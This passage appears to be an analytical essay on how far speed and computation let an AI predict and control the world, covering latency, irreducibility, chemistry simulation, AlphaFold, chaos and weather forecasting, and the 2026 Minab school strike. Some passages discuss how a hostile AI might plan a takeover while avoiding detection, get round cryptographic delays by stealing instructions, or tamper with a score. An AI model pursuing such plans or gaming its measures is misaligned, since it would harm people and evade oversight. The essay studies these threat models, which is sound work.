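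A single developer may struggle to keep a large lead in speed alone. DeepSeek's model, which anyone can download, produces tokens about 50% faster than Claude Opus 5 at its standard setting. The leading companies are ahead mainly in model quality, and a rival with a slightly worse model might be no slower to react.

### Distance

An AI can gain computing power by running across many data centres, but signals between them cannot travel faster than light. Takahashi points out that this limits how quickly a large distributed mind can respond as a whole. The human brain has a similar limit. Its response time of about 100 milliseconds reflects its size and the speed of its nerve signals.

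Two data centres on opposite sides of the Earth are about 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface. A signal would take 133 milliseconds to make the round trip at the speed of light in a vacuum, and about 200 in ordinary optical fibre. An AI that had to consult both data centres before each decision would react no faster than a person. Light crosses a 300-metre building in one microsecond.

The AI could avoid this delay by stationing copies of itself around the world in advance and letting each one respond to local events. The copies would have to keep their information and plans consistent, and Takahashi cites two results from computer science that show how difficult this is. According to the CAP theorem, when a network failure cuts some machines off from others, a distributed system cannot both keep their data consistent and answer every request, so a copy that has lost contact must either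 wait or risk contradicting the rest. According to the FLP impossibility result, if even one machine may fail, no procedure can guarantee that the others will reach agreement within a finite time.

Takahashi adds that systems can often get around these difficulties if they can wait for a failure to clear. The limits therefore matter most when an AI needs an immediate, coordinated response, such as when fighting another AI for control of a computer network. They hardly matter when the AI's plan takes a month or its opponent is a committee that meets once a week.

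### Fast decisions in the 2026 Iran war

The United States' war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, shows what can happen when a military speeds up only part of its decision cycle. American forces chose and planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user can select a target that AI has detected, compare available aircraft or weapons, order a strike and monitor its effects. The software condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

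O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That is about one every 86 seconds. In March the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI tools were helping leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

One of the strikes on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. Reports of the number killed range from more than 150 to more than 170, most of them children. The school stood on the site of a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to Albergotti, satellite images showed that it had gained new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources identified it as a school. But Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the military's own record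 of the site was out of date. According to the headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military "missed a note saying one was a school".

Accounts differ on how much the software was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Albergotti's sources also blamed analysts, who they said had failed to notice the changes in the images or to add the school to the targeting database. Albergotti argues that AI probably wouldn't have made that mistake.

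Later reports gave the software a larger role. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says that Pentagon investigators identified outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting as contributing causes. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* attributes similar findings to a Bloomberg report and calls the use of Maven excessive. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In late November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

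Human error and over-reliance on software could both have contributed. People failed to update the record, and faster planning can leave reviewers less time to notice that a record is wrong. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by MyJoyOnline, warns that an emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to verify targets. Maven sped up the planning without making the information any newer, so the military, like Hutter's faster agent, was making more decisions for each new observation.

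But the missing information was not hard to find. Albergotti notes that a simple internet search might have prevented the strike, and The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automated checks against services such as Google Maps. A computer could probably check 1,000 targets this way without slowing the campaign much, which would make the campaign's speed less dangerous.

Faster targeting did not win the war either. American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, and by July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that they had mostly exhausted their target list. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that the targeting systems do not address whether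 more strikes lead to strategic success. Maven helped to choose the next target, but an AI that could accurately simulate Iran's response might have advised a different campaign.

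## How far can the work of prediction be compressed?

To simulate every atom in a room faster than real time, a computer would need at least one memory cell per atom and would have to update those cells faster than the atoms move. No computer comes close, so a simulator can run faster than the world only by leaving most of it out. *Compression* means forecasting a system to a given accuracy with less computation than simulating it step by step would take.

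### Systems with and without shortcuts

A single planet circling a star is the classic example of extreme compression. Its orbit repeats, so to find its position on some future date, an astronomer divides the elapsed time by the length of one orbit, keeps the remainder and solves a short equation. A distant date takes hardly more work than a near one. Wolfram (2003), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, points out that nobody has to follow Earth around the Sun a million times to work out where it will be in a million years. (This is true of an idealised Earth, alone with the Sun. The other planets pull on the real one, so astronomers compute its path in small steps.)

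Rule 110 is a much simpler system with no known shortcut of this kind. It is a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update at once according to a fixed rule. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives the whole rule: a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s. A single 1 in a row of 0s grows into 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, and the pattern soon becomes intricate. Finding one cell's value after *t* steps by following the rule takes *t*² updates, which is a trillion updates for a million steps.

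In *A New Kind of Science*, his 2002 book on simple programs, Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if its outcome can effectively be found only by tracing each step. Wolfram accepts that a computer could always use a more complicated rule that does several steps at once, but each of those bigger steps may take as much computation as the small ones it replaces. Real shortcuts save far more computation. For some automata with repetitive or nested patterns, 20 steps of computation give the outcome of a million steps, because a million has 20 digits in binary.

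Wolfram expects irreducibility to affect almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple. This is a conjecture, and mathematicians have proved much narrower results.

### What mathematicians have proved

Cook showed that Rule 110 can emulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. With the right starting row, it can run any computer program, so a shortcut that worked for every starting row would also work for every program.

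Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 is *P-complete*. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, and P-complete problems are the hardest of these to speed up with parallel processors. If enough processors could predict *t* steps of Rule 110 in a number of steps that grew only as a power of log *t*, so that predicting a million steps might take a few hundred, the same kind of speedup would be possible for every problem in P.

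Wolfram strongly suspects that no such method exists, but says there is "no way yet known to establish this for certain". The theorem also doesn't rule out smaller speedups, such as a method that cuts a million steps to a thousand. Such a speedup would still be very useful to anyone trying to predict events before they happen.

Computer scientists were recently wrong about a similar conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the work needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. In October 2026, OpenAI's models found an algorithm that beats this limit. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports that Fedor Fomin, who wrote a textbook on the subject, said nobody he knew had expected it.

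AI has also proved new limits on computation. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the *permanent*, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, described this as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved efficiently. P ≠ NP was still unproved, though Aaronson was 96% confident in it. An AI looking for shortcuts cannot assume either that today's best algorithms are the best possible or that better ones exist.

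### Can anything fast-forward a quantum system?

There are stronger results for quantum mechanics, which governs atoms and electrons. A quantum system's *Hamiltonian* describes its energy and determines how it changes over time. *Fast-forwarding* the system means simulating a period of length *t* with work that grows more slowly than *t*, as the orbit formula does for a planet.

Some quantum systems allow exponential fast-forwarding, including collections of electrons that don't interact. But *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements* (Atia and Aharonov, 2016) showed that a general method for it would let quantum computers quickly solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Few computer scientists believe quantum computers can do this.

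That result leaves open whether a simulator could save a smaller amount of time by doing more of the work in parallel. *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* (Chia, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proves that no quantum algorithm can save time this way for every system, even with very many operations running side by side. The proof needs no unproved assumptions when the algorithm can learn about the system's Hamiltonian only by querying a black box, but it relies on an assumption from cryptography when the algorithm has a full description of the system.

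That assumption concerns calculations such as hash chains. A hash function scrambles its input into an unpredictable string of digits. If someone hashes a message, hashes the result, and repeats this a billion times, nobody knows how to find the last string without computing the others in order. A million processors are therefore no faster than one. Chia and colleagues describe quantum systems whose evolution carries out such a calculation. Anyone who could fast-forward those systems could also skip steps in the chain.

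These are worst-case results. *Fast-forwarding quantum evolution* (2021) notes that even when no method can fast-forward every system in a class, a computer may be able to simulate some of them much more quickly. The theorems do not show whether a particular battery material is one of these exceptions.

These results also don't imply that the real-time factor must be below 1. Chia and colleagues measure time relative to the strength of a system's interactions, because stronger interactions make it change faster. A simulator with much faster parts could still run faster than a slow system. But even late in a long forecast, each extra hour of simulated time would take about as much computation as the hour before.

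### Leaving out details

People rarely need to know the state of every part of a system. An office room contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) points out that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The temperature and pressure of the air are still easy to forecast, because they depend on averages over all the molecules.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how often the work of predicting cellular automata can be compressed. They used *coarse-graining*, which means grouping neighbouring cells into blocks, keeping only some of the information about each block, and looking for a new rule that predicts what was kept. This worked for 240 of the 256 simplest automata. They did not know whether the other 16 were impossible to coarse-grain or needed a longer search.

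One success was Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and recorded only whether each block was all 1s. They found that a block is all 1s three steps later if and only if it and both neighbouring blocks are all 1s now. To forecast a block after 3*t* steps, a computer can therefore skip the steps in between and check only whether the block and the *t* blocks on each side are all 1s at the start.

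Rule 110 can be coarse-grained too, but the result is less impressive. The sequence 01010 can appear in its starting row but never afterwards. A coarse-graining that tracks only whether a block of five cells is 01010 therefore predicts "no" for every later row, which is always correct but almost useless. Other groupings keep more information but save less work. One of them reduces the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 types.

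Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that an irreducible system can still be predictable at a coarse-grained level. Their experiments support this, but Rule 110 shows that the predictable properties may not be the ones people want to know about.

### When the details matter

A metal rod illustrates Takahashi's distinction between large-scale behaviour and finer-grained physics. An engineer can calculate how heat will spread along the rod much faster than the heat spreads, using a single number for how well the metal conducts. That number summarises countless collisions between atoms and electrons. The engineer can leave the collisions out because somebody has already measured their combined effect. For an alloy that nobody has measured, the engineer has to make and measure a sample or simulate the atoms.

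Simulating atoms is extremely slow. Chemical bonds vibrate so fast that a simulator has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). A very fast specialised machine might complete a million steps a second. Its real-time factor would be one-billionth, so it would take 32 years to simulate one second. A machine 1,000 times faster would still need about 12 days.

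Takahashi adds that when researchers do not know what process is at work, they have to test many hypotheses with physical experiments or simulations. That multiplies the time needed. An AI designing a new kind of computer chip could run into this problem if the chip depended on an effect nobody had studied.

### The cost of simulating chemistry

Scientists already know the relevant law of physics for chemistry. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in molecules and solids, but scientists can solve it exactly only for very small systems.

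The equation is hard to solve because it describes all the electrons together. Suppose a computer represents space as a grid with ten points in each direction. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions, two electrons have a million combinations of positions, and *N* electrons have 1,000^*N*. Each added electron therefore multiplies the memory needed to store a value for every combination by 1,000. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, which makes 10⁸⁴ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

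Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, *density functional theory* (DFT), keeps track of the density of electrons at each point in space instead of every combination of positions. This makes the calculation manageable, but chemists have to approximate how the electrons affect one another. The simplest version, called LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform gas. A method called GW represents their interactions more accurately but requires more computation. For small molecules, chemists often trust a method called coupled cluster, which requires even more computation than GW.

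The table shows how the computation needed for each method grows in its standard form, and how much a thousandfold increase in computing power would help.

| Method | Cost grows as | Cost of a system 10 times larger | Size gained from 1,000 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT with LDA | *N*³ | 1,000 times | 10 times larger |
| GW | *N*⁴ | 10,000 times | 5.6 times larger |
| Coupled cluster | *N*⁷ | 10 million times | 2.7 times larger |
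| Exact solution on a grid | 1,000^*N* | Impossible in practice | One more electron |

Takahashi argues that extra computing power generally brings only logarithmic benefits. That is right for the exact solution but too pessimistic for the approximations. Being able to simulate a system ten times larger could be a big advantage.

The computing time soon becomes prohibitive, though. If a calculation with 100 electrons takes one minute with LDA and 100 minutes with GW, one with 1,000 electrons would take about 17 hours with LDA and nearly two years with GW. With 10,000 electrons, LDA would take nearly two years and GW about 19,000 years.

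The methods that need less computation also make larger errors. One good test is a material's *band gap*, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell can absorb. LDA often underestimates the band gap by a factor of two or more. GW is much more accurate, but careful GW calculations have still been off by around 10% for crystals as simple as zinc oxide. Running LDA 1,000 times faster would not reduce its error, just as the phone reproduced ENIAC's flawed forecast.

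Even an exact solution would not always be enough. It might give the band gap of perfectly pure silicon, but a real piece contains impurities that change its properties. Someone would have to measure the impurities before a computer could predict how that piece would behave.

Rough calculations are still useful for narrowing down a search, as long as they don't rule out too many good candidates. A chemist with thousands of candidate materials can use a fast method to discard 90% of them and a more accurate method to discard most of the rest. A laboratory can then test the few that remain.

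### Could better algorithms reduce the cost?

The exponents in the table depend on the algorithms used. The computation DFT requires grows as the cube of system size mainly because the standard method works with large matrices (tables of numbers), and the simplest way of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations. Mathematicians have known since 1969 that fewer operations are enough, and by 2024 they had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains OpenAI's claim that, in autumn 2026, its models reduced the exponent to 2.25 and proved that it can go no lower.

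If DFT could take full advantage of this result, simulating a system ten times larger would take about 178 times as much computation instead of 1,000 times. But Maier says the result would not change practical computing. It describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become very large, and a method with a smaller exponent can be slower on matrices of the sizes people use.

The proved minimum is not a lower limit on the computation DFT needs either, because some DFT programs never multiply the full matrices. In many materials, electrons that are far apart hardly affect each other, so these programs ignore distant interactions. For large systems, the computation they need then grows only in proportion to *N*.

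A large quantum computer would remove the memory obstacle, because about 280 quantum bits could represent all 10⁸⁴ combinations for the electrons in the salt example. But it would still have to simulate how the electrons changed over time, and the limits on fast-forwarding would apply to it.

### Learned shortcuts: protein structure

The best evidence that AI can find shortcuts comes from proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Simulating each movement of its atoms is impractically slow. Even in simplified models, finding the fold with the lowest energy is *NP-hard*, which means a fast method for every case would also provide fast solutions to a huge range of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

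AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, avoided both problems. It learned to predict a protein's final shape from known structures and the sequences of related proteins, without simulating how the protein folds. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error was about the width of an atom. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now contains more than 260 million predictions and describes the system's accuracy as regularly competitive with experiment. By 2026, the system had largely accomplished the task it was built for, according to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*.

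The specialised machine described earlier would need 32 years to simulate a protein fold that takes one second. AlphaFold can often predict the final shape in minutes, which is more than a million times faster. It is still slower than the protein itself, so its real-time factor is below 1. In practice, it is useful because it is faster than laboratories, which can take months or years to determine a structure.

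AlphaFold's success is consistent with the proof that folding is NP-hard, because the proof covers every possible chain, including ones that would get stuck while folding. Organisms depend on proteins that fold quickly and reliably, so evolution has tended to eliminate the difficult cases. Other problems that an AI would meet in practice may also be easier than hardness results imply.

The shortcut also depended on about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined over several decades, which AlphaFold 2 learned from. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 each, replacing them would cost $17 billion. That is only about $65 per prediction when spread over 260 million predictions, but the experiments had to be done first. In a field without such a collection, an AI would have to pay for the data and wait for it before it could learn a comparable shortcut.

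Newer models extract more information from protein sequences, which are far cheaper to collect than structures. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, trained a language model on about 2.8 billion sequences and built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, on it. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that the resulting collection of predicted structures greatly enlarges the known range of proteins. Biohub also designed proteins to attach to chosen targets, and says that they worked in laboratory experiments. This suggests that learned models can help invent things as well as describe what exists.

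These models are less reliable on problems unlike those they learned from. AlphaFold 3 can predict how a protein binds to a small molecule, such as a drug. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, reported that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of generalisation. If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, AlphaFold 3 must have been right less than half the time. But the improvement also shows that AlphaFold 3's failures were not the limit of what models can predict.

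### Learned shortcuts: molecules and materials

Researchers can also train a model to imitate a slow simulation. In 2025, Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a dataset of more than 100 million density functional theory (DFT) calculations. These took about six billion processor-core hours, or roughly 60 hours per calculation. The developers estimate that models trained on such data can run about 10,000 times faster than DFT.

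The models would have to replace about 100 million DFT calculations to save as much computation as it took to produce their training data. A single long simulation could do this. Simulating how atoms move requires a new calculation at every femtosecond step, so covering 100 nanoseconds takes 100 million calculations.

A model of this kind inherits the errors of the calculations it imitates and can add its own. Several early general-purpose models of materials were trained mostly on atoms near their resting positions, and they underestimated the forces on atoms that had moved further away. Such a model might work well for simulating a crystal at room temperature but could go badly wrong when the same crystal breaks.

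Engineers already face a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy. In 2022, Nvidia described a learned model that did a three-hour chip-design calculation in three seconds, with 94% accuracy. At that speed, an engineer can compare thousands of layouts in a day. But the engineer would probably still run the three-hour version before paying a factory to make the chip, since a mistake then could waste months.

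### Compression depends on the question

Whether a system can be compressed depends on what someone wants to know about it. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape well, but does not show how the protein folds into it. It may also predict almost the same shape after a mutation that would stop the real protein from folding. Its prediction could be very useful to a researcher looking for a place where a drug might attach, but might be no help to one studying a disease caused by misfolding.

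Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that an advanced AI could kill everyone, describes a plan in which it designs proteins that assemble themselves into microscopic factories. Critics used to object that predicting how proteins fold might require planet-sized computers. Yudkowsky says he hears this objection less often since AlphaFold 2.

He is right that the critics underestimated how far the folding problem could be compressed. But an AI following his plan would also have to predict how the folded proteins would behave together, whether they would respond to its instructions, and what the factories would build. AlphaFold's success does not show that those predictions can be compressed too. If they can't, the AI would need to run experiments, which take time and might attract attention.

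However, the AI might be able to avoid a problem that has no shortcut. It could look for another plan that relied only on things it could predict, and keep a backup for the steps most likely to fail. Engineers similarly design bridges so that loads stay well below the level at which the bridge's behaviour becomes hard to calculate.

An AI's opponents could try to make the work of prediction harder to compress. Cryptographers already use long chains of calculations to create delays that extra processors cannot shorten. A government could use such a chain to lock a set of instructions until the calculations were complete. An AI with a million processors would have to wait almost as long as an AI with one, unless it found a flaw in the method or stole the instructions from someone who had already read them.

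## How far ahead can any simulator predict?

Even a computer with unlimited power would have to start its simulation from measurements of the present, which are never exact. Small errors often hardly matter. An astronomer who misjudges a planet's position by a kilometre today will be only slightly wrong about where it will be next year. But in a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is no better than a guess. Faster computing cannot prevent this, because it does not make the initial measurements more accurate.

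### The horizon of a chaotic system

Suppose a measurement of the starting state is wrong by a small amount δ₀, and errors grow at a rate λ. After a time *t*, the error is

δ(*t*) = δ₀ e^(λ*t*).

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error that the user can tolerate. Setting δ(*T*) equal to Δ and solving for *T* gives the prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

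The real-time factor does not appear in this formula, which already assumes a perfect model and a computer that makes no rounding errors. Better measurement extends the horizon by reducing δ₀, but only logarithmically. If errors double every day, halving the starting error adds one day to the horizon. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Adding another ten days requires measurements about a million times more precise than the original.

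### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, analyzes a simplified pinball machine. A ball bounces without friction between three discs, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the others. The player wants to keep the ball between the discs for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball is off to one side by a small distance *d* when it reaches a disc. Because the disc is curved, the ball meets the surface at an angle that differs from the intended one by at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles that difference, so the ball's new direction is wrong by at least 2*d*/*R*. After travelling the distance *L* to the next disc, the ball is off by at least 2*dL*/*R*, which is 5*d*, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

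An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit or miss the next disc. The table shows that the horizon depends little on the precision of the first measurement.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2.0 |
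| 1 micrometre | 6.3 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 12.0 |
| 1 picometre (a hundredth of an atom) | 14.9 |

A thousandfold improvement adds only about four bounces.

AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as a fundamental limit on precision, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which nobody can determine an object's position and velocity exactly at the same time. That seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball, the principle alone would allow a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is enough to predict about 22 bounces. The atoms in the ball and the discs jiggle by far more than that, so no real machine would get close. But the correction hardly weakens the argument, since ten million times more precision allows us to predict only ten more bounces.

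### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the most studied chaotic system. The idea that it can't be forecast more than about two weeks ahead goes back to 1966, when researchers found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for a limit. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and the small ones change fastest. An error about a single cloud grows within hours, then spreads to storms and eventually to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Suppose, for illustration, that errors take a week to spread from storms to whole continents, half a week from clouds to storms, a quarter of a week from parts of clouds to clouds, and so on. Measuring smaller and smaller things would then extend the forecast by 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … days, which never adds up to more than 14.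 If Lorenz was right, more precise measurements eventually add almost nothing to a weather forecast, whereas in pinball they always let you predict a few more bounces.

Selz and Craig tested this in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* using ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of the atmosphere. They ran it from groups of nearly identical starting states and measured how long the runs took to drift apart. When they reduced the differences from the size of today's measurement errors to about a tenth of that, the horizon grew as the logarithmic formula predicts. Below a tenth, each further reduction extended the horizon by less than the one before, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

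The exact figure depends on how much error a user will accept, and all the runs started from the same date in June 2021. Other simulations have given somewhat longer limits, such as 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

### Faster forecasts, slightly longer horizons

AI has made weather forecasting much faster. In December 2025, the US weather agency NOAA put into service an AI model that produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, a real-time factor of 576. It uses 0.3% of the computing resources that the agency's conventional model uses, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip, a factor of more than 21,600.

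Accuracy has improved too, but by much less. Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company says a gain of one day normally takes about a decade. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, September 2026) reported that DeepMind's forecasts of hurricanes' paths had so far that year been more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

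An extra day's warning can save many lives, but it is a small gain compared with the increase in speed. Google DeepMind has used much of that speed to compute more possible futures for each cyclone, now 1,000, up from 50 a year earlier. If a storm has a 1-in-500 chance of suddenly intensifying, 50 accurate simulations have about a 10% chance of including such a case, and 1,000 have an 86% chance. A faster simulator can therefore give a much better picture of the possible outcomes, even when it cannot predict which one will occur.

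### Could the limit be longer than two weeks?

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to challenge the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecasts with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecasts more accurate. The adjustments were about as large as the errors in ordinary estimates of the atmosphere's state, and they reduced the error after ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases with longer adjustments, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days.

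Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim present the forecasts as evidence that such starting conditions exist. If so, a future AI with much better sensors might find them in advance.

The main doubt is again whether the adjustments improved the starting conditions or just compensated for GraphCast's flaws. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The difference is partly because Pangu-Weather could not use all of the adjusted data. In their November 2026 study, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. With this rule, the adjusted conditions alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without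 it, while the reduction in Pangu-Weather's error rose from 14% to 21%. This suggests that the adjustments did improve the starting conditions, but by much less than GraphCast's results implied.

The same study found that GraphCast could fit past weather even more closely if it received a separate correction for each day of the forecast. That could easily be overfitting, where the corrections suit one stretch of weather and would be useless for any other. Vonich and Hakim now say this makes them less certain of their earlier conclusion about 30-day forecasts.

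Using AI models to measure the limit is also problematic. Selz and Craig tested six, and none reproduced the fast growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather's results implied no limit on how far ahead it could forecast, given good enough data. GraphCast showed a limit of 15 to 17 days, but this came from numerical noise that depended partly on the type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four AI models that forecast probabilities.

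In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They compared official versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days and showed no rapid growth of tiny errors. The version with one-hour steps showed something like this growth, but stayed skilful for only two days. The researchers think AI models forecast well because they learn the average effect of small motions on large ones, without simulating the small motions and their fast-growing errors. Such a model can be an excellent forecaster and still be a poor guide to how predictable the real atmosphere is.

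Vonich and Hakim reasonably reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, which contains all the small motions. If those motions always ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting conditions should have produced accurate forecasts for four. They suggest that small errors may affect the large scale only weakly. Running a conventional model such as ICON from their adjusted starting conditions would be one way to test this. If its forecasts also stayed accurate for several weeks, the case for a longer limit would be much stronger.

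Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes a still longer estimate of about 129 days. Zoltan Toth and Wei Zhang calculated that incoming sunlight takes this long to replace all the energy in the atmosphere. Sunlight carries random quantum noise, so they argue that none of the information needed for a forecast can remain by then. This is an upper bound, and it does not show that anyone could forecast nearly that far ahead.

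The best-supported limit for forecasting a particular day's weather is still two to three weeks ahead. Even if the true limit is longer, reaching it would require better measurements, which a faster computer would not provide.

### Does unpredictability limit power?

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that, because of chaos, even a superintelligence with unlimited thinking ability that still had to obey the laws of physics could never become very good in some domains. Without reliable predictions to plan with, they say, "intelligence becomes much less useful".

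A superintelligence might still be very good at predicting the statistics of a chaotic system when it can't predict the details, just as a climate scientist can be sure that July in London will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any day in July. But in some chaotic systems the statistics also shift unpredictably, so this kind of forecast fails too.

Critics object that a limit on prediction is not a limit on success. AI Impacts itself acknowledges that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, keeping it away from the discs as much as they can. Knowing the 12-bounce limit therefore doesn't help estimate the highest score a player could get, and the same would be true of a limit of six bounces or 120.

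Engineers do much the same. A trebuchet, a medieval siege engine, throws its missile from a sling on a swinging arm. The arm and sling can behave like a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos. Hastings Greer, an enthusiast interviewed in *Applications of Chaos*, says that a trebuchet won't win competitions if simulating it means following that motion while errors double many times. The winning designs release the missile before small errors grow large enough to affect the throw.

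This strategy works only if some predictable route leads to the goal. Pinball machines have ramps because their designers put them there, but a predictable route to world domination may not exist. Heninger and Johnson could fairly say that an AI would need another plan if its first one depended on the weather in a certain place three months later. But an AI has many plans to choose from, so to show that it would fail, someone would have to show that every promising plan depends on chaotic events it can't predict.

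Critics also say that if chaos prevented effective planning, people could not have built cities or flown to the Moon. This is a good objection to the claim that chaos makes a powerful AI impossible, but Heninger and Johnson claim only that in some domains there is little room to improve on human ability. That limit would protect humanity in general only if people had already found most of the useful regularities in the world. A model with a 28 km grid recently improved cyclone forecasts, which suggests that useful regularities remain to be found even in the weather.

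### Steering what nobody can forecast

An AI that can keep correcting a chaotic system may not need to predict it. Suppose a machine could measure and adjust the pinball's path to within a millimetre after every bounce. The error would grow to about five millimetres by the next bounce, when the machine would correct it again. The ball could keep going between the discs for a million bounces, although nobody could predict more than two from the same measurements without corrections.

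To control a system in this way, an AI needs a prediction horizon longer than one decision cycle. If each cycle takes a time *c*, the error grows to δ₀e^(λ*c*) before the next correction, and this has to stay below Δ. In other words,

λ*c* < ln(Δ/δ₀).

Speed matters much more here than in forecasting. An AI that completes its cycle ten times faster can control a system whose errors grow ten times faster, using the same sensors. Getting the same benefit from better measurement could require an enormous increase in precision. In the pinball example, the error grows fivefold with each bounce (λ*c* = ln 5). Keeping it below five millimetres with ten bounces between corrections would require a starting error of about half a nanometre instead of a millimetre.

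In a fusion reactor, for example, the hot gas is turbulent and would escape in a fraction of a second without control. Computers keep it in place by adjusting the magnetic fields around it thousands of times a second, and they don't have to forecast every swirl. Some systems can be controlled without even measuring them. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down will stay up if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

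But an AI can correct only what its sensors and machinery can reach, and faster thinking does not speed them up. It must also be able to push hard enough to change the outcome. In a chaotic system, a small push can have a huge effect, so in principle a slight disturbance today could divert a hurricane that would otherwise strike in two months. But choosing the right disturbance would require the two-month forecast that chaos rules out. The alternative is to make many small corrections as the storm develops, and nobody has equipment that can do this across an ocean.

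An AI could often get what it wanted without controlling the chaotic system. Moving houses away from the coast protects people from hurricanes whatever path each storm takes. A pinball player who cared only about the score could open the machine and change the displayed score.

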